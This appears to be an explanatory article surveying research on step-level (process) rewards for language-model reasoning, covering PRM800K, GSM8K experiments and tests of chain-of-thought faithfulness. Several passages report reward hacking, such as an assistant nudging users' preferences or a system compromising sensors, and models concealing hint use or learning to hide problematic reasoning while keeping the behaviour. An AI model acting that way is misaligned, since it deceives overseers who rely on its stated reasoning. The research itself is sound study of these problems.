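# Step-level rewards for AI reasoning: plausible steps versus steps that drive the answer

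## What a step reward is, and three things a step can be

A language model usually writes out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering a hard question. Developers often improve this reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward*, or *step reward*, goes to each step of the chain of thought.

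Supporters of step rewards expect them to produce reasoning that people can read and endorse, while critics expect reasoning that looks right whether or not the model used it to reach the answer. This disagreement is hard to state or settle without distinguishing a few things people can mean by "a good step".

### Reward models and their two uses

No program can reliably check every line of an argument in ordinary language, so developers usually train a second model to score the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained two such models to judge solutions line by line on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The outcome-supervised model learned from labels that recorded, on every line, whether the whole solution ended in the right answer. The *process reward model* (PRM) learned from labels that recorded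 whether the steps so far were correct, which human annotators supplied by marking the first major mistake.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on harder mathematics with far more labels. Their annotators marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, where positive meant both correct and reasonable. The PRM trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. Other developers get step labels from models or automatic sampling, which changes what the labels measure.

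A PRM can then be used in two ways, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call test-time scaling and reinforcement learning for policy learning. The simplest version of test-time scaling is *best-of-N*. The policy writes N solutions y₁, …, y_N to a problem x, and the system returns the one with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). This leaves the policy's weights unchanged (*RewardBench 2*, 2025), so it will keep producing the same mixture of good and bad solutions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if the reward model is flawed, picking the top-scoring response can also make reward hacking worse. (Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.)

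In reinforcement learning, step scores are used to update the policy, and this is the only use that changes how the policy reasons. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested both reinforcement learning and selection. Training with a reward at the end of each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. Using PRM scores to select among the trained model's solutions then raised accuracy to 89.1%.

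Lightman and colleagues tested how well a PRM ranks solutions. They reported that their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, well ahead of an outcome-supervised model. They deliberately did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show what a policy would learn to write if the same PRM rewarded each step. Selection also becomes part of training when developers train the policy on the selected solutions. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, continued from there, and then fine-tuned the policy on the finished solutions.

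### Plausible, valid and operative steps

A step is *plausible* if a reader or grader would accept it as correct. It is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. It is *operative* if changing or removing it would change the policy's answer or the probability of that answer, and *idle* otherwise.

In an invented problem, a hall has 120 chairs. Workers remove 29 and then bring in 4 rows of 6. How many chairs does the hall have now? The right answer is 115, but suppose a model writes these five steps and answers 117.

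| Step | Plausible | Valid | Operative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hall starts with 5! chairs. | no | yes | no |
| 2. 120 − 29 = 91. | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. 91 is prime, so the chairs left cannot form equal rows. | yes | no | no |
| 4. 4 rows of 6 make 26 chairs. | no | no | yes |
| 5. 91 + 26 = 117. | yes | yes | yes |

Step 1 is true, since 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. The model didn't need it, and a grader who mistakes the exclamation mark for a typo will reject it. Step 3 is false, since 91 is 7 × 13, but most people would accept it because 91 looks prime. Nothing later in the solution uses it. Step 4 is an error that any careful grader would catch, and the answer depends on it. If you replace 26 with 24, the model answers 115. Step 5 is correct given the steps before it, although the total is wrong.

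A careful reader can fill in the first two columns from the text with some arithmetic, but not the last column. It describes an imaginary model, and another model could write the same five lines with different entries there. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from a competition geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and later made a similar remark that the error might lie in the coordinates of point A. The researchers restarted the model many times from just before and just after each remark and counted how often it reached its original answer. The remark about the setup made no difference, while the one about point A raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that had to find such influential steps from the text alone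 did better than chance, but the best of them, without special training, scored only about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would have allowed.

Du and colleagues define the importance of a step as its *advantage*, the chance of reaching the answer with the step in place minus the chance just before it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the problem plus the text so far, a is the new step, V(s) is the probability of the answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability once the model has committed to a. This captures one sense of "depends on" and leaves out another. A strong model that loses the line 120 − 29 = 91 will simply write it again, so the line has an advantage near zero. Change the 91 to 81, though, and the answer may well fall by ten. The definition of an operative step used here covers both cases, but an experiment usually measures only one of them.

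*Faithfulness*, the usual term in this literature, means the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is broader than any of the three properties. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues require faithful reasoning to be sound, causally relevant and complete, meaning that it discloses whatever mattered to the conclusion. A chain in which every step is operative could still leave something out. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

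### Testing whether a step is operative

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues described two tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that researchers still use. For the *truncation* test, they sampled 100 chains of thought for each question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, cut every chain after each sentence in turn, and made the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer with the last four sentences missing, those sentences probably had no effect on the answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions.

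The *mistake-insertion* test corrupts one step and lets the model continue from there. In one example, the model had to take 24% of 30%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model computed 6% instead of its earlier 7.2% and chose a wrong option from the list, so the step was clearly operative.

*CRoS* (2026) identifies a basic confound in truncation: the cut removes information along with the step, so a changed answer may show only that the model had less to go on. The cut can also break the format in which the model is supposed to answer. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), stopping a structured line of reasoning after its second step lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. That is below the 44.7% average for answering from memory without retrieved documents, which suggests that the model was stuck in a half-finished template. Truncation can also understate a step's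 importance, because a capable model can redo the missing work without writing it down. The removed steps then look unnecessary, although the model may have relied on them before the cut. Deleting a single sentence and letting the model continue does not fully solve the problem, because the same content can reappear later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples repeatedly until the content stays away, and only then measures the effect.

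With inserted mistakes the main trouble is silent repair. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sorted what a model does after a corrupted step into three outcomes: it follows the mistake to a wrong answer, corrects it openly, or carries on as if the right step were still there. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the last of these accounted for 94.5% of cases on GSM8K, and the model followed the mistake in only 3.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the mistake in 40.9%. (The split between open and silent repair depends heavily on the instructions to the judging model. The share of followed mistakes does not.)

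When a model recovers the right answer from a corrupted chain, Jia and Mu infer that the written chain did not determine the output. That is a fair inference about the corrupted chain but weaker evidence about the original one. A model might copy 91 from its own text when the line is correct, but recompute the number when the line is changed to 81. The original step would then have affected the answer, but the test would score it as having no effect. Models can also correct errors that no experimenter introduced. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later adds up the sides using the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change.

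Mistake insertion can also overcount operative steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts to look up and compared two interventions on the same items. Editing the text of a step switched the answer to the predicted alternative in 88.2% of cases. The second intervention, activation patching, left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal activations at that step with activations from a run in which the step had come out differently. This switched the answer in 76.9% of cases. One possible reason for the gap is that the model reacts to the contradiction between an edited step and the rest of the text. The tasks were artificial and the models small, but the result is a reason to treat text-editing scores as an upper bound.

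The *hint* test changes the question rather than the reasoning. A researcher adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", picks out the cases where the model switches to B, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. Barez and colleagues cite mention rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025. These rates show that a chain of thought can omit something that mattered, but not that the steps it includes had no effect. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint but that never mentioned it, and placed it under the original question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more probable, so the steps had carried the hint's influence without naming it. However, the study's automatic check for mentions was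 poor and may have missed some.

A step can also report a hint without influencing the answer. When Du and colleagues added a hint to moral-judgement questions, the share of responses with at least one influential step fell from 58% to 15%. The small model they tested had mostly settled on its answer before it began to write, so a sentence reporting the hint could have as little influence as the rest. Whether a model mentions an influence also depends on its habits of disclosure. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), all 15 open-weight models tested more often recorded their decision to follow a user's preference when it came in the user's message than when a software tool returned it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), models tended to write out their use of a hint even where they could have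 followed it without mentioning it.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Critics of step rewards can mean either of two things. The weak claim is that step rewards are indifferent to whether a step is operative. For a *text-only grader*, a person or model with no access to the policy's internal computation, this is close to a matter of definition. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, a standard PRM computes

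r_t = σ(f_θ(x, s₁:ₜ))

where x is the problem, s₁:ₜ is the text up to step t, f_θ is the scoring model and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula refers to what the policy did with the step. A competent but hurried grader of the chairs solution would pay for steps 2, 3 and 5 and withhold payment for 1 and 4, and would do the same whatever stood in the last column. The indifference is complete only so far as the text gives no clue to a step's role, and labels from automatic sampling or rewards built on causal tests may be exceptions.

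The strong claim is that step rewards push a policy towards plausible steps at the expense of steps that drive the answer. Best-of-N results cannot establish this, however lopsided the selection, because the claim is about the effects of training. Testing it requires measuring both properties in policies trained with step rewards and in comparable policies trained on outcomes alone. The claim also needs a reason why the two properties would compete. Giving no extra credit for steps that drive the answer does not penalize them, and a policy could in principle earn full marks for every step while also using every step to reach its answer.

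## The case that step rewards produce reasoning people can check

Supporters of step rewards expect that a policy that earns full marks for its steps also uses them to reach its answer. They point out that an outcome reward goes to any route to the right answer, including a lucky guess, a memorized result or two mistakes that cancel out. Training then makes successful routes more common, whether or not a reader could follow them.

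With a step reward, the reasoning matters as well as the answer. The policy earns the reward only for steps the grader accepts, so if people provide the labels, training favours reasoning that people endorse.

A third premise links that reasoning to the answer. A language model writes its text in sequence, and each new word depends on everything before it. By the time the model answers, the endorsed steps are part of its input, so they should also be the steps it uses. For a problem x, a chain of thought s and an answer a:

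p(a | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(a | x, s)

A step reward acts directly on the first factor by making endorsed chains more likely. Supporters also need the second factor to vary with s, so that a different chain would lead to a different answer. The formula allows this but doesn't guarantee it. If a model can work out the answer from x alone, p(a | x, s) may be almost the same for every chain, and the written steps then have little effect on the answer. This seems to have happened on Lanham and colleagues' easy science questions.

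This third premise is the contested one. Uesato and colleagues ran the experiments that are the main early evidence for step feedback, but even they warned that a written trace does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. They made an exception for strictly modular systems.

### Ought's modular version

The exception matters because an influential early version of the argument was about modular systems. It came from Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022, points out that people often trust a result because they understand how it came about. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes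 unfold.

Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way. A developer would break a long task into short subtasks that each make sense alone, and train a component for each on human demonstrations or feedback. For question answering, one network would turn questions into web searches, another would pull relevant extracts from the results, and a third would condense long answers into short ones.

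One reason to reward steps is that some outcomes, such as those of forecasts over several decades, arrive too late to learn from, while people can judge a forecasting method today. The other reason is safety. Any outcome a developer can measure is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable system might find it easier to raise the measurement by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. Uesato and colleagues give a milder example of an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which could increase its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, a later change in users' preferences does not add to the reward for the action that caused it.

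In a system like Ought's, the third premise is close to true by design, because the condensing network has only the long answer and whatever it memorized in training to work from. In a chain of thought, by contrast, one network writes every step and the answer, and it has access to the question throughout.

Ought's discussion of MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi, shows why the difference matters. One part of MuZero looks like a model of the world, but its developers trained all the parts together to maximize reward, so that part need not represent the world in a way a person could interpret. The same could be true of a line in a chain of thought that looks like a calculation. Ought's safety argument also rested partly on limiting the opaque computation inside each component, which scoring the text of one large model does not do.

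Even the modular version has problems. Ought conceded that developers can almost always improve any single metric by training the whole system end to end, after which the components lose their separate meanings. A commenter on the post doubted that complicated process-based systems are easier to understand. The commenter argued that someone who knows which outcome a system was optimized for may predict its failures better than someone faced with thousands of lines of hand-written code.

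### Reasoning errors in grade-school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested the first two premises with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They measured *final-answer error*, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, human annotators checked the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each of ten systems.

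The researchers started with two kinds of policy. They gave few-shot policies five worked examples in the prompt and none of the dataset's other written solutions. They trained supervised policies to imitate the dataset's solutions line by line, which they count as process-based training. They then trained some policies further by *expert iteration*, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes many solutions, a rule selects some of them, and the policy is trained to imitate the selection.

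The methods differed in their selection rule. Final-answer RL kept solutions with the right answer. ORM-RL kept the solution that the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) scored highest. PRM-RL used the PRM to choose each step in turn. At test time, every system generated 96 solutions and picked one, either by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model.

| Policy | Selection at test time | Trace error, % (range) | Final-answer error, % |
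|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | majority vote | not measured | 41.5 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Supervised | majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Supervised + final-answer RL | majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Supervised | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Supervised | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
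| Supervised + final-answer RL | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Supervised + ORM-RL | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Supervised + PRM-RL | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

With majority voting, the few-shot policy trained only on final answers got nearly as many problems right as the policy that imitated human solutions. But about one in five of its correct answers followed reasoning with a flawed step, compared with about one in nine for the imitator. In one of its solutions, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The policy correctly computed six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and finished with the right answer of 12 for two days. In another, the last worked line gives the water that leaked into a boat as 1.6 litres, but the final answer is 16, which is correct, so that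 line as written did not produce it. Both solutions would have earned the full outcome reward, as expected from the first premise.

The trace-error figures are noisy. Each range runs from the share of solutions that both annotators marked as flawed to the share that at least one did, and the ranges for 19.8% and 11.4% overlap a good deal. Annotators agreed on 87% of solutions, but since most solutions were fine, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the final answer is right, it can be hard to tell whether a step was wrong or just badly worded.

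PRM-RL comes closest to what supporters propose because it trained the policy on step scores. When the same PRM selected the solutions, trace error was 3.8% for PRM-RL and 3.5% for the supervised policy without reinforcement learning, so the further training brought no visible gain in step quality. The researchers measured PRM-RL's trace error only after this selection, so the result doesn't show how much the policy itself had learned. When each policy wrote its most likely solution, final-answer error fell from 41.1% for the supervised policy to 34.4% with PRM-RL, about the same as the 35.0% with final-answer RL.

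Step-level supervision showed no clear advantage on unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder collection, error rates were between 60% and 70% under every kind of supervision. Solutions picked by the PRM were wrong 67.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for those from the few-shot policy trained on final answers.

These experiments support the first premise, and they support the second where the feedback came from imitation or selection. They don't test the third, because lower trace error means that more of the written steps are valid, and steps can be valid even if the answer doesn't depend on them.

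### A reward model that learned to check steps from answers alone

The system with the lowest trace error in the table, 3.4%, used a reward model trained without step labels. The few-shot policies allow a cleaner comparison because they were not trained on human solutions either. When the ORM selected among their solutions at test time, trace error was 12.4% after training on final answers and 5.5% after training on the ORM's scores.

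Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Such a model can probably recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer and compare it with the one given. So the ORM had partly learned to give step feedback, which it passed on to the policy. The researchers cautioned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

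Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to judge solutions. The model wrote out its thoughts, labelled each step, and then gave a verdict on the answer, but its reward depended only on the verdict. Training on 3,200 solutions raised its score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, from 60.3 to 85.2. Two earlier outcome-only methods reached at most 45.3 on a related model, even with 197,000 solutions.

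Fan and colleagues also derived a lower bound on what such a judge must learn about steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the judge's written thoughts Z carry about the true step labels Y, beyond what its first reading R of the solution already contains. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that first reading. H_b(P_e) grows with the judge's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which steps were correct. If that term is small, a judge can reliably predict hard-to-guess outcomes only if its thoughts contain information about the steps. If wrong steps often lead to right answers, the term is large and the bound guarantees little. The experiments fit this pattern, since the same method raised another model-judging score, for agents that use tools, only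 from 43.7 to 49.1.

This weakens but doesn't remove the contrast supporters draw between step rewards and answer rewards. A policy can get useful step feedback from a model trained only on answers, but the guarantee is weaker when right answers and sound steps don't occur together, which are the cases people want step labels for.

### PRM800K and the claim about interpretability

The DeepMind PRM was trained on 1,560 annotated solutions. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, suspected that step labels would show a clearer advantage if there were more of them. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions that a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first step they marked negative. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that the team's current PRM rated highly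 but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. Of the labelled solutions, 14% reached the right answer.

The instructions had annotators judge something close to whether a step contributed to the solution. A neutral step was correct and reasonable, while a positive one also had to make progress towards the solution. But the researchers counted neutral steps as positive when they computed a solution's score, because this worked slightly better, so a sound but pointless step barely lowered the score. The annotators were also judging progress in the written argument, which may differ from what led the model to its answer.

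The PRM's lead over the outcome-supervised model (ORM) grew as the number of candidate solutions rose. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, choosing among 100 solutions gave 72.9% correct with the PRM, 63.8% with the ORM and 61.3% with majority voting. Because the two reward models had been trained on different data, the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. The models trained on step labels again did better. On the easiest problems, the PRM's accuracy held up as the number of candidates rose, but the ORM's fell slightly, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the ORM mistakenly scores highly.

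The PRM could accept wrong steps too. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The probability that he returns the same colour is 1/3, because two of the six balls in his bag are that colour. The PRM accepted a step that counted only one way to do this for each colour, which led the solution to answer 1/6.

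Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision has several advantages for AI safety. They said it is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning because it encourages models to follow a process that people endorse. They also called it inherently safer because it rewards good reasoning directly, while outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for it. They described its "alignment tax", the performance lost by choosing a safer method, as negative because the process reward model (PRM) picked more correct answers.

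The researchers never trained the policy on the PRM's scores, so their experiments did not test the claim about interpretability, which was an argument about what a policy would learn from such training. (They did fine-tune the policy to put each step on a new line, but they chose the training solutions by their final answers.) The negative alignment tax is also a result about using the PRM to select solutions, not to train the policy.

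OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), said that the method "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning endorsed by humans, which would be true only of a policy trained on PRM scores. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) goes further and takes the success of PRM800K to suggest that step feedback can guide models to more faithful reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) did include step checks in a policy's reward, and concludes from a 4–5% gain in accuracy on harder problems that these checks encourage faithful reasoning. But accuracy is poor evidence that the steps are valid, and even weaker evidence that they drive the answer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul trained a very small model on GSM8K. Step rewards gave higher accuracy than outcome rewards (63.7%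 against 53.8%), but in a sample of 45 problems, fewer of the solutions were logically well formed (22% against 40%).

### A theorem that excludes shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, try to prove that step rewards force a policy to reason. They divide what a policy can learn from a problem into a reasoning feature C, the logical structure that determines the answer, and a shortcut feature S, a surface pattern that predicts the answer only on the training problems. They assume that S is much easier to learn than C, and that once S is known, C doesn't help predict the outcome reward during training. Under these assumptions, a policy trained on outcome rewards tends to learn the shortcut, which fails when the problems change.

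*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that learning from whole-solution rewards is not inherently harder, statistically, than learning from step rewards, as long as the data cover enough of the possible behaviour. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Chen and colleagues, because they assume training problems on which the shortcut works, and such data don't cover the cases that would expose it.

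Their theorem about step rewards concerns a policy that maximizes

Σₜ E[log P(Rₜ = 1 | Zₜ)]

where Zₜ is the policy's state at step t and Rₜ = 1 means that the step passes verification. It states that if the shortcut cannot generate valid steps throughout, and so fails verification, then no policy that relies on the shortcut is optimal.

That condition already contains most of the conclusion. If shortcuts fail the step check, a policy that does as well as possible on it isn't using a shortcut. Critics of step rewards doubt that shortcuts fail the check. The proof includes the concession that a shortcut-based policy would have to invent plausible-looking steps, followed by the assertion that these would fail because a shortcut is too simple to produce a consistent chain.

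The mathematics does not fill the gap. The proof moves from the premise that invented steps carry almost no information about their rewards, I(Zₜ; Rₜ) ≈ 0, to the conclusion that the policy must score badly. But that quantity is also zero if the grader accepts every step, because the reward never varies, and the policy then gets the highest possible score.

A second problem is that the proof treats the shortcut and the reasoning as alternatives. A large model could take its answer from a memorized pattern and write out a valid derivation beside it. Even a perfect grader would pass every step, though none of them may have contributed to the answer. Chen and colleagues argue that, with an imperfect grader, the result still holds if the grader's blind spots and the policy's shortcuts don't coincide. That is a further assumption, and training a policy against a grader rewards it for exploiting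 those blind spots.

Their experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. They took 472 problems from MATH and changed the rules, for example by requiring addition before multiplication. On the original problems, outcome-supervised and process-supervised versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 79.2% and 81.1%. On the altered ones, they scored 43.6% and 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. The outcome-supervised models often restated the new rule and then calculated in the usual order, which made the restatement an idle step. The paper gives few details of how the process-supervised versions were trained, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. The experimenters also altered only the problems and did not edit the chains of thought. The results therefore show that the process-supervised models' answers reflected the new rule much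 more often, but not whether the rule affected the answers through the written steps.

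## The case that step rewards select for steps that look correct

Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision rewards models for "following" a chain of thought that people endorse. Critics object to the word "following" because a grader who reads a chain of thought can reward the model for writing it, but cannot see whether the model used it to reach its answer.

### Two policies, one text

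Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. A text-only grader gives a reward R(x, s) that depends only on the problem x and the reasoning text s.
2. Whether a step in s is operative depends on the policy's parameters as well as on x and s.
3. Two policies can therefore write the same text for the same problem, one using a given step to reach its answer and the other not.
4. Both policies earn the same step rewards for that text.
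5. So step rewards give training no direct reason to prefer the policy that uses its steps.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses a programming example to explain the second premise, which may seem odd because a written calculation looks like a record of how the writer got the result. The Catalan numbers, which turn up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can keep a list of these numbers and compute each new one from all the earlier ones, so it needs the 14 to get to 42. Another program could use the closed formula (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!) and print the same list without ever reading it, so deleting the 14 would make no difference to its later results. A reader therefore can't tell from the list which calculation produced it.

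Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, built something close to this with language models. For tasks such as counting the business days between two dates, they fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on the same 5,000 reasoning texts per task. One copy saw only the question, while the other also found the correct answer in its prompt. The researchers then measured how much each copy needed its reasoning:

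Nec = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

Here p is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and p₀ is the probability with the reasoning removed. A necessity near 1 means that the model needed the reasoning, and a value near 0 means that it didn't. The measure is very sensitive when both probabilities are close to 1, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 gives 0.34. During training, necessity dropped in the copy that had the answers, relative to the other copy. This was almost guaranteed, because the answer stayed in the prompt when the reasoning was removed. A grader who saw the whole prompt would also know to suspect that the model had used the supplied answer, but would have no such clue if the answer came from the policy's memory.

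Some advocates of supervising the reasoning process concede this point. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a chain of thought as a process the model follows on the way to its answer, but says nobody can verify that the model needed it to reach that answer.

The supporters' own formula, which multiplied p(s | x) by p(a | x, s), makes the conclusion more exact. The average step reward for a policy with parameters θ is

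J(θ) = Σₛ p_θ(s | x) · R(x, s)

The second factor, the chance of the answer given the chain, is missing. Training on J may still change how the answer depends on the chain, but only as a side effect of the same weights producing both. An outcome reward does contain the second factor, so if a developer combines the two rewards, only the outcome reward directly encourages the policy to use its steps. It does so only where using them makes the answer more accurate.

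*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a small example of what can happen without a score for the final answer. The researchers were training a model to judge other models' responses, and they multiplied a score for its written rationale by a score for its verdict to get the reward. When they used only the rationale score, the judge began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. They mention this only in a brief note, and judging responses is different from solving problems, but the result is what one would expect from the formula.

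Step rewards can also favour operative steps indirectly. Suppose the policy in the chairs problem mistakenly writes 120 − 29 = 81. If it is using its steps, it will probably continue with 81 + 24 = 105, which follows from the line before. If it worked out the answer separately, it may write 91 + 24 = 115, and a grader who checks each line against the earlier ones will object that the 91 is unexplained. Over many attempts, a policy that ignores its own text loses some reward this way. This pressure is weak if the policy seldom makes mistakes, and absent if the grader looks at each line in isolation.

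### What would turn indifference into a preference

The argument so far shows that step rewards don't distinguish a policy whose steps drive the answer from one whose steps are idle, but it doesn't show that training selects for idle steps, because the rewards give them no direct advantage. Outcome rewards have the same limitation, since two policies that give the same answer earn the same reward regardless of how they used their reasoning.

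Critics need at least one further assumption to reach the strong claim, which might be that plausible text is easier to learn than reasoning that drives the answer. This is believable for some graders. A language model has seen many worked solutions before reinforcement learning starts, so it can already imitate their layout and confident tone, and a small adjustment may satisfy a careless grader sooner than a better method would. But when the grader is careful and the problem is unfamiliar, the policy has to get the numbers right to write acceptable steps. That is most of the work of solving the problem, and using the correct numbers after that is easy.

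Critics might instead assume that the policy's real reason for its answer would score badly if written down. For example, a policy might choose B because the question mentions a professor who favours B. A grader looking for a derivation will mark down a step that says so. The policy can then raise its reward by ignoring the professor or by leaving out the sentence. If the professor is usually right, an outcome reward favours leaving out the sentence and still following the professor. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that training a model not to write problematic reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour, although the effect has not appeared in every experiment and may depend on whether the rewards conflict.

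Neither assumption follows from the premises about what the grader can see. Each could hold for some combinations of task, policy and grader but not others.

### The survey's "faithfulness bias"

In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat the critics' worry as a form of reward hacking, which they call *faithfulness bias*. They say it arises when a reward model favours plausible-sounding explanations over faithful ones.

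The survey separates faithfulness from correctness and from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the chain. A model can reach the right answer and present a sound but fictitious derivation, or it can accurately record bad reasoning. A step can also influence the answer without describing how the model used it. In another of Levy and colleagues' examples, a program stores every Catalan number with 10 added and subtracts the 10 whenever it reads the list. The stored list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The program uses every entry, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will misunderstand them.

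Pan and colleagues think better reward design could in principle fix the other biases they discuss, such as a preference for long answers. They consider faithfulness bias harder to fix because a reward model receives only text and so cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a rationalization after the fact. But a grader that cannot distinguish the two has no reason to favour one of them, so this explanation supports only the weak claim, and their definition is closer to the strong one.

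As experimental evidence of an actual preference, the survey cites James Chua and Owain Evans, who found that models trained with a reward model that reads the entire chain of thought preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones, for every model and cue tested. This is evidence of a preference for unfaithful reasoning, but the reward models scored whole responses rather than individual steps. The experiments also used a version of the hint test, which measures whether a model discloses the hint rather than whether its steps drive the answer.

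Outcome rewards avoid that pressure but don't solve the problem. Pan and colleagues cite Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, who found that outcome-based training improved faithfulness at first and then stopped helping. When this training made a model exploit a spurious signal more often, the model did not become more likely to mention the signal. The survey also reports that small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used their chains of thought most actively but were no more faithful.

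### When a policy has to use what it writes

Supporters can reply that on hard problems a policy must use its written steps to reach the answer. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and a result at the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it again. A calculation with more consecutive stages than the stack can hold must therefore go through the text.

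Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of basic operations it can perform between one interpretable point, such as a written token, and the next. Since there are many ways to carry out the same computation, they take the one with the shortest longest chain:

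Depth(f) = min over circuits C computing f of (longest path in C)

where the circuits must be of reasonable size, which rules out a giant table of answers. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations at the maximum text length. Longer texts add very little, because the depth grows only with the logarithm of the length. In a network with recurrent layers, which pass internal state from one token to the next, the depth would grow in proportion to the length.

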